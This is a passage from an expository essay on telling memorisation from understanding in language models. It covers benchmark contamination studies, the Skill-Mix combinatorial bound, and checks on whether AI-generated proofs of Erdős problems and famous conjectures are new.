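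Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and several families, including Phi and Mistral, showed a drop at almost every size. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not just memorised answers. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Their developers might have filtered the data better, or the models might have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

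The researchers also tested whether leaked questions explained the drops. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they saw in training, so the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. The correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was 0.36, which suggests that leaks explain only part of it. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the questions a relatively low probability. Its training had included feedback on individual steps of reasoning, which may have taught it GSM8K's solution methods without showing it the questions. The Llemma models had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

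### Altering old questions

Writing and checking 1,205 problems by hand is slow. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *GSM-Symbolic*. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with blanks, then filled each template in 50 ways to produce 5,000 questions. A model that had learned how to solve the problems should do as well on these as on the originals, but one that had stored the original answers should do worse.

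Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the altered questions. The score of Gemma2-9b, a small model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%.

In a harder version, the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but was not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o answered 63.1% of such questions correctly, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 18.0% correctly. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. The kiwi error is poor evidence of retrieval, however, because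 a system that had never seen the original question could make the same mistake.

The smaller drops may be partly chance. Gemma2-9b's score fell by 7.9 points, and the margin of error on its original 87 right answers out of 100 is 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or 6.6 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the GSM-Symbolic analysis left out this uncertainty in the scores on the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they did not think extensive statistical testing would add much, but conceded that their results were not significant under the critics' assumptions.

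In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the original models with a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. All 20 had fewer than 30 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a guessing test, which asks a model to fill in a hidden part of a test item. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated problems. This suggests that the models had absorbed some of the older material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

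*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared 88 university-level proof problems that appear online with 126 that do not. Human graders scored five leading systems on both groups, and the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.017 higher for the online problems. The largest difference for any one system was 0.067, which could easily be chance. Contamination from copies that were easy to find online evidently did little to raise these scores, but the training data could still have contained an "offline" problem in different words.

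### Separating memorisation from difficulty

A model can score lower on new questions because it memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than in the original questions. After they accounted for this, the drop in score was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For another small model, Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. Only two models showed a drop for which the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data.

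With a clean version of the same model, a tester can measure the difference in difficulty and subtract it. *CoEval* (2026) describes an experiment in which a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, memorised 200 questions from a public science benchmark. It then scored 100% on those and 74% on 100 fresh questions, a gap of 26 points. Before the memorisation, the model had scored 62.5% on the 200 questions and 53% on the fresh ones, so the fresh ones were harder to begin with. The part of the gap due to memorisation is

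(100 − 74) − (62.5 − 53) = 26 − 9.5 = 16.5 points.

With so few questions, the margin of error on this estimate is about 15 points if one treats the four scores as independent.

The training raised the score on the memorised questions by 37.5 points and the score on the fresh questions by 21, so more than half of the improvement carried over to questions the model had never seen.

For a commercial model, there is usually no uncontaminated version to compare it with. The checks used for GSM1k offer a substitute. People and pre-2021 models had not memorised GSM8K, so their results could show whether the new problems were harder. In controlled experiments, researchers can avoid the problem by splitting one benchmark. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) leaked 660 GSM8K test questions to models and held back the other 659. Even then, a gap of zero between scores on the two sets does not prove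 that a contaminated model has returned to its original state.

The way a tester alters a question matters too. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) used three rules for altering logic puzzles: change little on the surface, keep the principle and the difficulty, and change the answer. Under these rules, a model that repeats the stored answer gets the new puzzle wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) breaks the second rule in its harder set, where small edits make the original method useless. A model that still applies that method shows that it relies on it. But the new problems also require harder skills, so memorisation alone may not explain the drop in the total score, and a tester has to read the wrong answers to see which ones used the original method.

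### How similar is too similar?

The novelty criterion is easy to apply when the training data contain the same question word for word, but much harder when they contain a different question with the same solution, which is the most common kind of semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of their duplicate pairs by type and found that 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs were different problems with the same algorithm. Restatements, paraphrases and translations, which most people would call copies, made up 27% and 30%, respectively.

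A training item that teaches a method should not count as a duplicate of a question that uses it. A student who reads about a method in a textbook and then uses it on a new problem has learned something, not just retrieved an answer. If such items did count, EQUATION would fail the criterion, since anyone who has learned d = 0.5 × g × t² can solve every ordinary question about falling objects. Spiesberger and colleagues themselves describe gains on unseen questions as generalisation, even when they suspect it is shallow.

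Defining duplicates by wording alone causes the opposite problem. Suppose someone improves LOOK-UP to recognise any paraphrase of a question about a time in its table. It would then answer questions whose exact words it had never stored, but every answer would still come from the table.

Asking whether learning one item is enough to solve another raises a further difficulty, because the answer depends on the learner. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, trained small models on ten descriptions of each of 500 invented facts, such as a film director called Paxton presenting an idea to a producer called Helen. The models could complete 76–87% of the training sentences word for word, but correctly answered only 10–24% of questions such as which director had presented the idea. With some practice in the question format, they reached 16–31%. Learning the sentence about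 Paxton would be enough for a person to answer the question, but it usually wasn't enough for these models, even though they could recite it.

How the training data present an item also affects whether a model memorises it or learns from it. In the experiment with realistic doses, Qwen3 scored 99.2% on the seen half and 65.6% on the unseen half after training on four exact copies of each mystery. With four retellings of each mystery instead, it scored 73.6% and 68.9%. The model mostly learned the answers to particular mysteries from the copies, while the retellings improved its scores on both halves by similar amounts. Memorising and learning are therefore matters of degree, and the difference between the seen and unseen scores is one way to measure them.

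A claim of novelty therefore has to say which training items would count as too similar:

| Training items that count as too similar | What a correct answer rules out if there are none |
|---|---|
| The same question in the same words | Word-for-word recall |
| The same question in any wording or language | Recall of a stored answer to that question |
| Any question with the same method of solution | Use of a method learned from a worked example |

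The middle row is the most reasonable standard for a claim of understanding, because understanding a subject mostly means applying methods learned from others. By that standard, the MBPP exercise about 0s and 1s is new to a model that has seen only the problem about sums, but the question about the falling apple is not new. The last row suits the stronger claim that a model has devised a method itself. Testers can avoid some of the argument about similarity by asking for combinations of skills too numerous for any training data to contain, or by setting problems that nobody has solved.

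## Counting combinations the training data cannot contain

Some tests have so many possible questions that no training data could contain an answer to each. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) proposed one such test, usually written Skill-Mix, which requires a model to show several familiar skills at once in a short text. Any large language model's training data will include each skill many times, but the skills can be combined in billions of ways, and a tester can estimate how many of these combinations the data could contain.

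### How Skill-Mix works

Yu and colleagues chose 101 skills that have an entry or listing on Wikipedia, such as using a metaphor, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as beekeeping. For each question, a program picks k skills and one topic at random. The model must write at most k − 1 sentences about the topic that together show all k skills. For k = 5, there are about 79 million sets of skills, so the 100 topics give about 7.9 billion possible questions.

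One question with k = 4 asked for a text about duelling. GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that showed the four skills like this:

- **Metaphor:** the duel is a "dance with steel".
- **Common-knowledge physics:** victory is as certain as "an object's fall to the ground".
- **Statistical syllogism** (arguing from what is true of most cases to a particular case): the duellist is nimble, "just like most others of my reputation".
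- **Self-serving bias:** only "an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy" could explain a defeat.

The boast ran to four sentences, one too many, but GPT-4 corrected this when the researchers asked it to check its answer.

Each text could earn k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The main grader, also GPT-4, marked every text three times, and the majority verdict decided each point. The model under test wrote three texts for each combination, and the combination counted as a success if at least one text got full marks.

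Yu and colleagues then made the test stricter in two ways. They gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name, and they left out 17 skills that are common in ordinary writing. GPT-4's success rate at k = 5 fell by two thirds:

| Skills to combine (k) | Original rules | No credit for naming a skill | Common skills also left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| 3 | 68% | 63% | 66% |
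| 4 | 52% | 45% | 48% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| 6 | 29% | 19% | 8% |

None of the other nine models succeeded even once at k = 4 under the strictest rules. The test is hard for people too. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

### Deriving the bound

Let p_s be the average share of short passages that show a given skill, p_t the average share on a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the training data. L also serves as the number of passages, since a passage can start at any sentence.

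1. If skills and topics occur independently, a passage shows a particular set of k skills and a particular topic with probability p_s^k × p_t.
2. The training data therefore contain an average of E = p_s^k × p_t × L passages for each combination.
3. If there are M possible combinations, the data contain at most E × M of them, and fewer if some occur more than once.
4. A model with success rate α succeeds on α × M combinations.
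5. Even if it succeeds on every combination in its training data, at least αM − EM of its successes are new. As a share of all its successes, that is 1 − E/α.
6. This share is more than a third if α > 1.5 × E, which is to say α > 1.5 × p_s^k × p_t × L.

Some skills are more common than others, but using their average frequency does not underestimate the total, because uneven frequencies only lower it. Two skills with frequencies of 1% and 3% occur together in 0.03% of passages, while two at 2% occur together in 0.04%.

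Yu and colleagues estimated the three quantities from RedPajama, a public collection of training text with 1.2 trillion tokens. They put L at no more than 50 billion sentences. GPT-4 judged thousands of random three-sentence passages, which gave upper limits of 0.0144 for p_s and 0.0022 for p_t after the researchers had left out the common skills. The results are

k = 5: E = 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 0.068, so the threshold is 1.5 × 0.068 = 10.2%

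k = 6: E = 0.0144⁶ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 0.00098, so the threshold is 0.15%

GPT-4's 12% and 8% are both above the threshold. By step 5, at least 43% of its successes with five skills and at least 99% of those with six were new combinations.

The result for five skills is fragile because the 12% success rate represents only about five successes. The *SKILL-MIX* code drops any set that includes one of the 17 common skills, which leaves about 39 in 100 random sets of five. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so GPT-4's true rate could easily be below 10.2%. With six skills, GPT-4 succeeded only about three times in 32, but a model with a true rate of 0.15% would do that well in fewer than one in 10,000 runs of the test.

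The thresholds also depend on passage length. The skill frequencies come from three-sentence passages, but an answer can have four sentences when k = 5 and five when k = 6. If a skill's frequency grows in proportion to length, the thresholds rise to 43% and 3.2%. GPT-4 then fails with five skills and passes by a much smaller margin with six.

### Larger training sets

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, repeated the calculation for 2 trillion tokens and put the chance that a five-skill combination is in the data at 11%. This agrees with the earlier figure, since 0.068 × 2/1.2 = 0.11. They used 11% as the threshold, without the 2023 factor of 1.5. A model that scores above 11% must have produced some new combinations, while a score above the 2023 threshold guarantees that more than a third of the model's successes are new. GPT-4 scored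 12%, below the 17% that the 2023 method would require for 2 trillion tokens. With the larger dataset, the share of GPT-4's successes guaranteed to be new falls from 43% to about 5%. Zhao and colleagues also note that GPT-4's training data may have been larger than 2 trillion tokens.

The next table gives the 2023 threshold for training sets of several sizes, assuming the text is otherwise like RedPajama. Olmo 3's pre-training used 5.9 trillion tokens, and 18 trillion is fifteen times the size of RedPajama.

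| Training tokens | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 trillion | 10.2% | 0.15% | 0.002% |
| 2 trillion | 17% | 0.25% | 0.004% |
| 5.9 trillion | 50% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 18 trillion | 153% | 2.2% | 0.03% |

At 18 trillion tokens, a test with five skills can't establish novelty by this method, because the threshold success rate is above 100%. The data would contain about one passage for each combination on average. If these passages were scattered at random, about 36% of the combinations would still be missing, but the bound allows for the worst case, in which every passage shows a different combination. Adding a sixth skill solves the problem, because each extra skill lowers the threshold by a factor of about 69.

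GPT-4's scores date from 2023 and are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, for which few Skill-Mix results have been published. A test of a current model would need at least six skills per question and a new list. Yu and colleagues released only 10 skills and 10 topics, to make it harder to train for the test. These allow 2,520 questions with five skills, few enough for training data to contain an answer to every one. Developers may also deliberately add combinations to the training data. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a way to generate training examples that cover difficult combinations of skills. Frequencies measured on ordinary web text would not account for these examples.

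### Dependent skills and unreliable graders

The bound assumes that skills occur independently, but some naturally occur together. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) used only rhetorical and literary skills in its version of Skill-Mix, because other pairs of categories, such as logical and rhetorical skills, overlap more. Yu and colleagues checked independence for pairs of skills but found that checking larger groups would take too many resources.

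Skills could pass the check on pairs and still cluster in larger groups. If each skill after the second were twice as likely to appear in a passage that already shows the others, the RedPajama threshold would rise from 10.2% to 82% for five skills and from 0.15% to 2.4% for six. GPT-4's 8% would still exceed the threshold for six. Using more skills is therefore a reasonable reply to the objection if the dependence is mild, but strong clustering could invalidate the test at k = 6 too.

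Grading errors matter more when successes are rare. If a model never succeeded but the grader wrongly gave full marks to 4% of its texts, the best-of-three rule would produce a measured success rate of 1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%, enough to pass the threshold for five skills.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4's grades were not this arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, regrade answers from a small model they had trained. On questions with five skills, GPT-4 gave full marks on 6% of combinations, Claude did on 10%, and both did on 5%, so Claude confirmed most of GPT-4's passes. But two language models can make the same mistakes. In a small trial by Yu and colleagues, the models awarded the point for making sense more than 90% of the time, and human graders were stricter.

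### Why unseen combinations should become possible

Yu and colleagues based Skill-Mix partly on the theory in Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). In the theory, each piece of text is produced from a random handful of skills, and a reader needs all of them to understand it. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that use that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that use all of them.

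As developers increase a model's size and training data, its errors in predicting text fall at a fairly regular rate. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions fall in step with the avoidable part of these errors, which roughly halves when model and data both grow tenfold. Because the texts mix skills at random, a model can't reduce its overall mistakes while remaining bad at most combinations. Arora and Goyal prove that, under their assumptions, competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in scale.

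Much of this competence must extend to combinations the model has never seen. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion combinations of four. A model that is competent at even 10% of them can handle 40 trillion combinations, while the RedPajama dataset has at most 50 billion sentences.

The theory concerns understanding texts, not writing them, and real texts don't mix skills at random. Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models can learn to combine skills. They used GPT-4 to write 13,957 short texts showing one, two or three skills, and fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, on them. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested the models on combining skills from other categories, such as logic and reasoning, which the fine-tuning texts had shown only one at a time. Fine-tuning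 raised LLaMA's success rate with three of these skills from 4% to 37%, and Mistral's from 8% to 49%. Mistral's rate with four skills, more than any fine-tuning text combined, rose from 1% to 26%.

Practice with single skills helped LLaMA-2 much less with combining them. It raised the model's success rate on one skill from 46% to 87%, but its rate on combinations of three only from 4% to 5%. Combining skills therefore seems to be a separate ability, which a model can learn on some skills and apply to others.

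More recent experiments had similar results. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, learned two logical skills separately and could then use both in one text with high accuracy. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that image generators handled new combinations better after training on many different combinations, and that this variety mattered more than the number of images.

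### Is recombination enough?

Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had gone beyond being a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it correctly used combinations absent from its training data. This doesn't answer the original charge that language models stitch phrases together, since doing that also produces new combinations.

A better argument for counting recombination as understanding is that people show understanding this way too. If a student has seen self-serving bias only in examples about exams but can invent a duellist who shows it, the student has probably grasped what the bias is. The length limit also makes it harder for a model to pass by joining stock sentences, because one sentence for each skill would always be one too many, and the result would have to make sense as a whole.

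But a new combination can still be very close to something in the training data. If we ignore the topic, the same calculation gives about 31 passages in RedPajama for each set of five skills. A model could take one about gardening and change the words to fit a duel, which comes close to using a semantic duplicate. The expected number of passages falls to 0.45 with six skills and 0.006 with seven. A tester who wants to rule out a model reusing a passage by changing its topic should therefore use at least seven skills, one more than GPT-4 faced.

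The prompt also helps the model by defining every skill and including an example. The example for one fallacy argues that surgeons are criminals because they cut people with knives. In a failed answer about the Ottoman Empire, GPT-4 asked whether "all men who wield knives" are essentially criminals. A search of the training data would not reveal that GPT-4 had adapted the prompt's example to the topic.

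Success on Skill-Mix with enough skills is good evidence that a model can combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar settings. This is part of understanding, but the test never requires a skill that the model hasn't seen. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) examined a task that does. After training on basic one-dimensional skills, models improved only weakly at building k-d trees, which organise points in two or more dimensions and require operations that the training had not covered.

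## Checking whether a new result is new: AI proofs in mathematics

Testers can also use unsolved mathematical problems to apply the novelty criterion. If nobody had proved a theorem before a model's training ended, the training data can't have contained a proof of it, however large or secret those data are. The tester can then skip searching the data or estimating how often skills occur together, but still has to establish that nobody had proved the theorem, which can be harder than checking the model's proof.

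Much of the early evidence concerns problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them when he died in 1996. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that catalogues them, and AI developers began to use it as an informal benchmark. The label "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the problems labelled "open".

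### From 700 problems to five

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind tried all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. They used Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported how many answers survived each stage of checking:

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
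|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier passed | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new answers | 5 | 0.7% |

The verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary mathematical language, passed more than two wrong answers for every correct one. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to ask. Aletheia had often misinterpreted a technical term, and some problem statements had errors that made them too easy. Such answers may well be new, but only because nobody had a reason to write them down.

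The slowest stage was checking whether the remaining answers were already in the literature. The number of apparently new answers fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions. It may have fallen again since then, because Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* credits the project with four new solutions and nine old ones. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

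### Rediscovery and novelty

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 answers into four categories:

- **Literature identification** (five problems): Aletheia found that a published solution already existed.
- **Independent rediscovery** (three problems): Aletheia produced a correct solution, and people later found an earlier one.
- **Partial AI solution** (three problems): Aletheia gave the first correct answer to one part of a problem.
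- **Autonomous resolution** (two problems): Aletheia gave the first correct solution to the whole problem.

The novelty criterion concerns how the model reached its answer, whereas mathematicians give credit to whoever was first. A student who works out a proof of Pythagoras's theorem without having seen one hasn't retrieved the proof from memory, even though the theorem is ancient. A model's independent rediscovery would meet the criterion for the same reason. Being first matters to a tester only because it rules out the model having seen the whole solution.

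Without that guarantee, it is hard to tell whether a rediscovery was independent. Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't looked up the solutions, but logs don't show what a model learned in training. They call it "subconscious plagiarism" when a model reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source.

The team suspects that this happened with Problem 1089, which asks how many points guarantee at least n different distances between them. On a flat surface, three points can all be the same distance apart but four can't, so four points guarantee two distances. Erdős asked how this number grows with the number of dimensions. Aletheia correctly answered that it is close to dⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! when n is at least 2 and the number of dimensions, d, is large. Bannai and Bannai had already settled the question in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper,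 apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. That paper never appears in Aletheia's log, but its sequel appears many times. Under the team's rules this counts as an independent rediscovery, though the team considers plagiarism very likely.

### How an old result can pass for a new one

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained it from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already found this paper, but its answer went through the argument without mentioning Erdős and cited the paper only in the last line. Without that line, a reader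 could easily have taken the answer for an original proof.

Problem 397 concerns the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, which we can write as C(m). For example, C(2) = 6, because there are six ways to choose two things from four. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of such numbers equal a product of different ones. Aletheia found a formula that produces infinitely many examples, starting with

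C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

C(3) × C(4) is 20 × 70 = 1,400, C(2) × C(6) is 6 × 924 = 5,544, and C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). Since 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, the two sides are equal.

GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a tool called Aristotle, later found the same solution. Then someone noticed that almost the same question had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's Mathematical Olympiad team, and that a commenter on a mathematics forum had called it "too easy". The two AI systems may have agreed because both had learned from the competition question, or just because the formula is easy to find. If Aletheia's training data included the question, Aletheia's answer fails the novelty criterion under any definition of similarity that includes rewordings.

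The First Proof project tried to prevent such surprises by using problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had not published, but a solution to one of the first round's problems still surfaced online. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the organisers ran four AI systems themselves in the second round and had 30 expert referees review the 39 submissions. The referees assessed novelty and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

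Obscure problems are especially risky to use in a test of novelty. Feng and colleagues explain that AI answers to Erdős problems often turn out to be old because the solutions are too simple to attract attention when a human finds them. They think it highly plausible that people also found the remaining "new" solutions years ago but didn't bother to publish them. This is much less likely for a famous problem, since anyone who solved one would want others to know.

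### New theorems from known methods

Barreto and Price had more success with Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others. They had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro by January 4, 2026, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. But Feng and colleagues, including Barreto, noted that the solution appears to be inspired by earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, so the method may not have been new.

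The human prompts also contributed to the result. Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price then had fresh copies of the chatbot check each answer until one looked sound.

Problem 1051 was the best example of novelty among Aletheia's answers. It asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational, which means that no fraction p/q of whole numbers equals them. Take the sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, in which each number is the square of the one before. The problem concerns sums such as

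1/(4 × 16) + 1/(16 × 256) + 1/(256 × 65,536) + …

For this example, the argument is short:

1. Suppose that the sum equals p/q.
2. Remove the first two terms and multiply what is left by q × 4 × 16 × 256. The result must be a positive whole number, because this product cancels every denominator.
3. But the result is also about q/1,024. If we remove three terms and include 65,536 in the product, it is about q/262,144.
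4. Repeating this eventually gives a number below 1, whatever q is. No positive whole number is below 1, so the sum can't equal p/q.

Aletheia's proof also covers sequences that grow less regularly, which takes more work. Feng and colleagues could not identify an earlier human argument that directly inspired the proof, but its basic idea is classical, and a similar argument shows that e is irrational. They judged that none of the five apparently new answers was worth a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

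### Famous problems

The evidence became much stronger on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the unit distance problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model found a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so following the literature would have led the model towards the wrong answer.

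The proof used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". He added that no previous AI-generated proof had "come close to that". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction "intimidating".

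Other mathematicians soon found uses for the approach. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, about the sums and products of sets of numbers. If experts take up a method and solve other problems with it, they probably didn't have it before. Their use of it is better evidence of novelty than an unsuccessful literature search. But the tools were already known, so someone who thinks recombining known material isn't understanding could still object.

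In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate this started about how much credit belonged to humans and how much to machines. On the day of the announcement, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released related results that they had obtained with significant help from AI. Terence Tao (2026) called these results a "remarkable achievement". Their main idea clearly came from humans, since, as Tao explained, they extended an approach that two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had developed.

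On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with results on more than 370 problems. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) notes that most of them came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for human guidance. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. It would take an enormous effort to check all these results against the literature as thoroughly as Feng and colleagues checked 13.

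Later that month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the conjecture was that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and many published results had relied on it. As with the unit distance problem, only following the literature would have led a model away from the right answer.

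### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as randomly placed numbers would be. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, we would expect about 78,600 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis limits how large such differences can become.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's Claude models. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks: the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, the code proved exactly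 that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Together these checks establish that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. A Lean proof can be correct without containing any new mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Claude agents had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was leading his own project to write one, was impressed, but he said that the proof follows the existing literature and "adds nothing", according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

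The Riemann proof can't be a copy in this sense, because mathematicians had no proof to copy. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft.

It is much harder to say how many of the ideas in Alpöge's proof are new. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on "very initial analysis" the proof appears to use the full power of modern work in two advanced areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres also reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. So the proof relies heavily on human work, but it may also contain important new ideas. Nobody can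 yet tell which ideas are new, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title makes fun of the idea that language models only stitch phrases together, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will need years to explain the proof in their own terms.

Even when a proof comes with a readable version, that version may be a poor guide to the proof's ideas. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the written one. Someone who judged the novelty of the written argument would be judging a different proof from the one Lean checked.

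### What a new theorem establishes

If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it did not retrieve the whole proof. This refutes the claim that language models can only repeat their training examples, but the model may still have found most of the steps in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small, overlooked change to existing methods can solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to tell whether an idea is really new.

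It is also unclear how often the models fail. In a 2026 lecture cited by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao complained that developers announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost, and leave the amount of human guidance unclear. Failures don't make a successful proof less new, but they matter when judging a model's ability. A model that solves one problem in a thousand is much less capable than one that solves half of them, even if both produce the same proof.

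Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark to provide this missing information. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found them. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours, and no human help or internet access. Lean checked every proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's 68 attempts cost up to $300 each, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

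Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of these was a problem from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The largest number in a set of n powers of two like this one is 2ⁿ/2, and mathematicians had found sets of n numbers in which the largest was only about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this fraction can't be made arbitrarily small, but Astra proved that it can.

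The repeated attempts also provide some evidence about whether Astra was retrieving stored proofs. A model that had stored a proof would probably give the same argument each time. Astra disproved one conjecture six times and proved another four times, and on a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each. Its two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same, but a model could also reach the same argument twice by reasoning.

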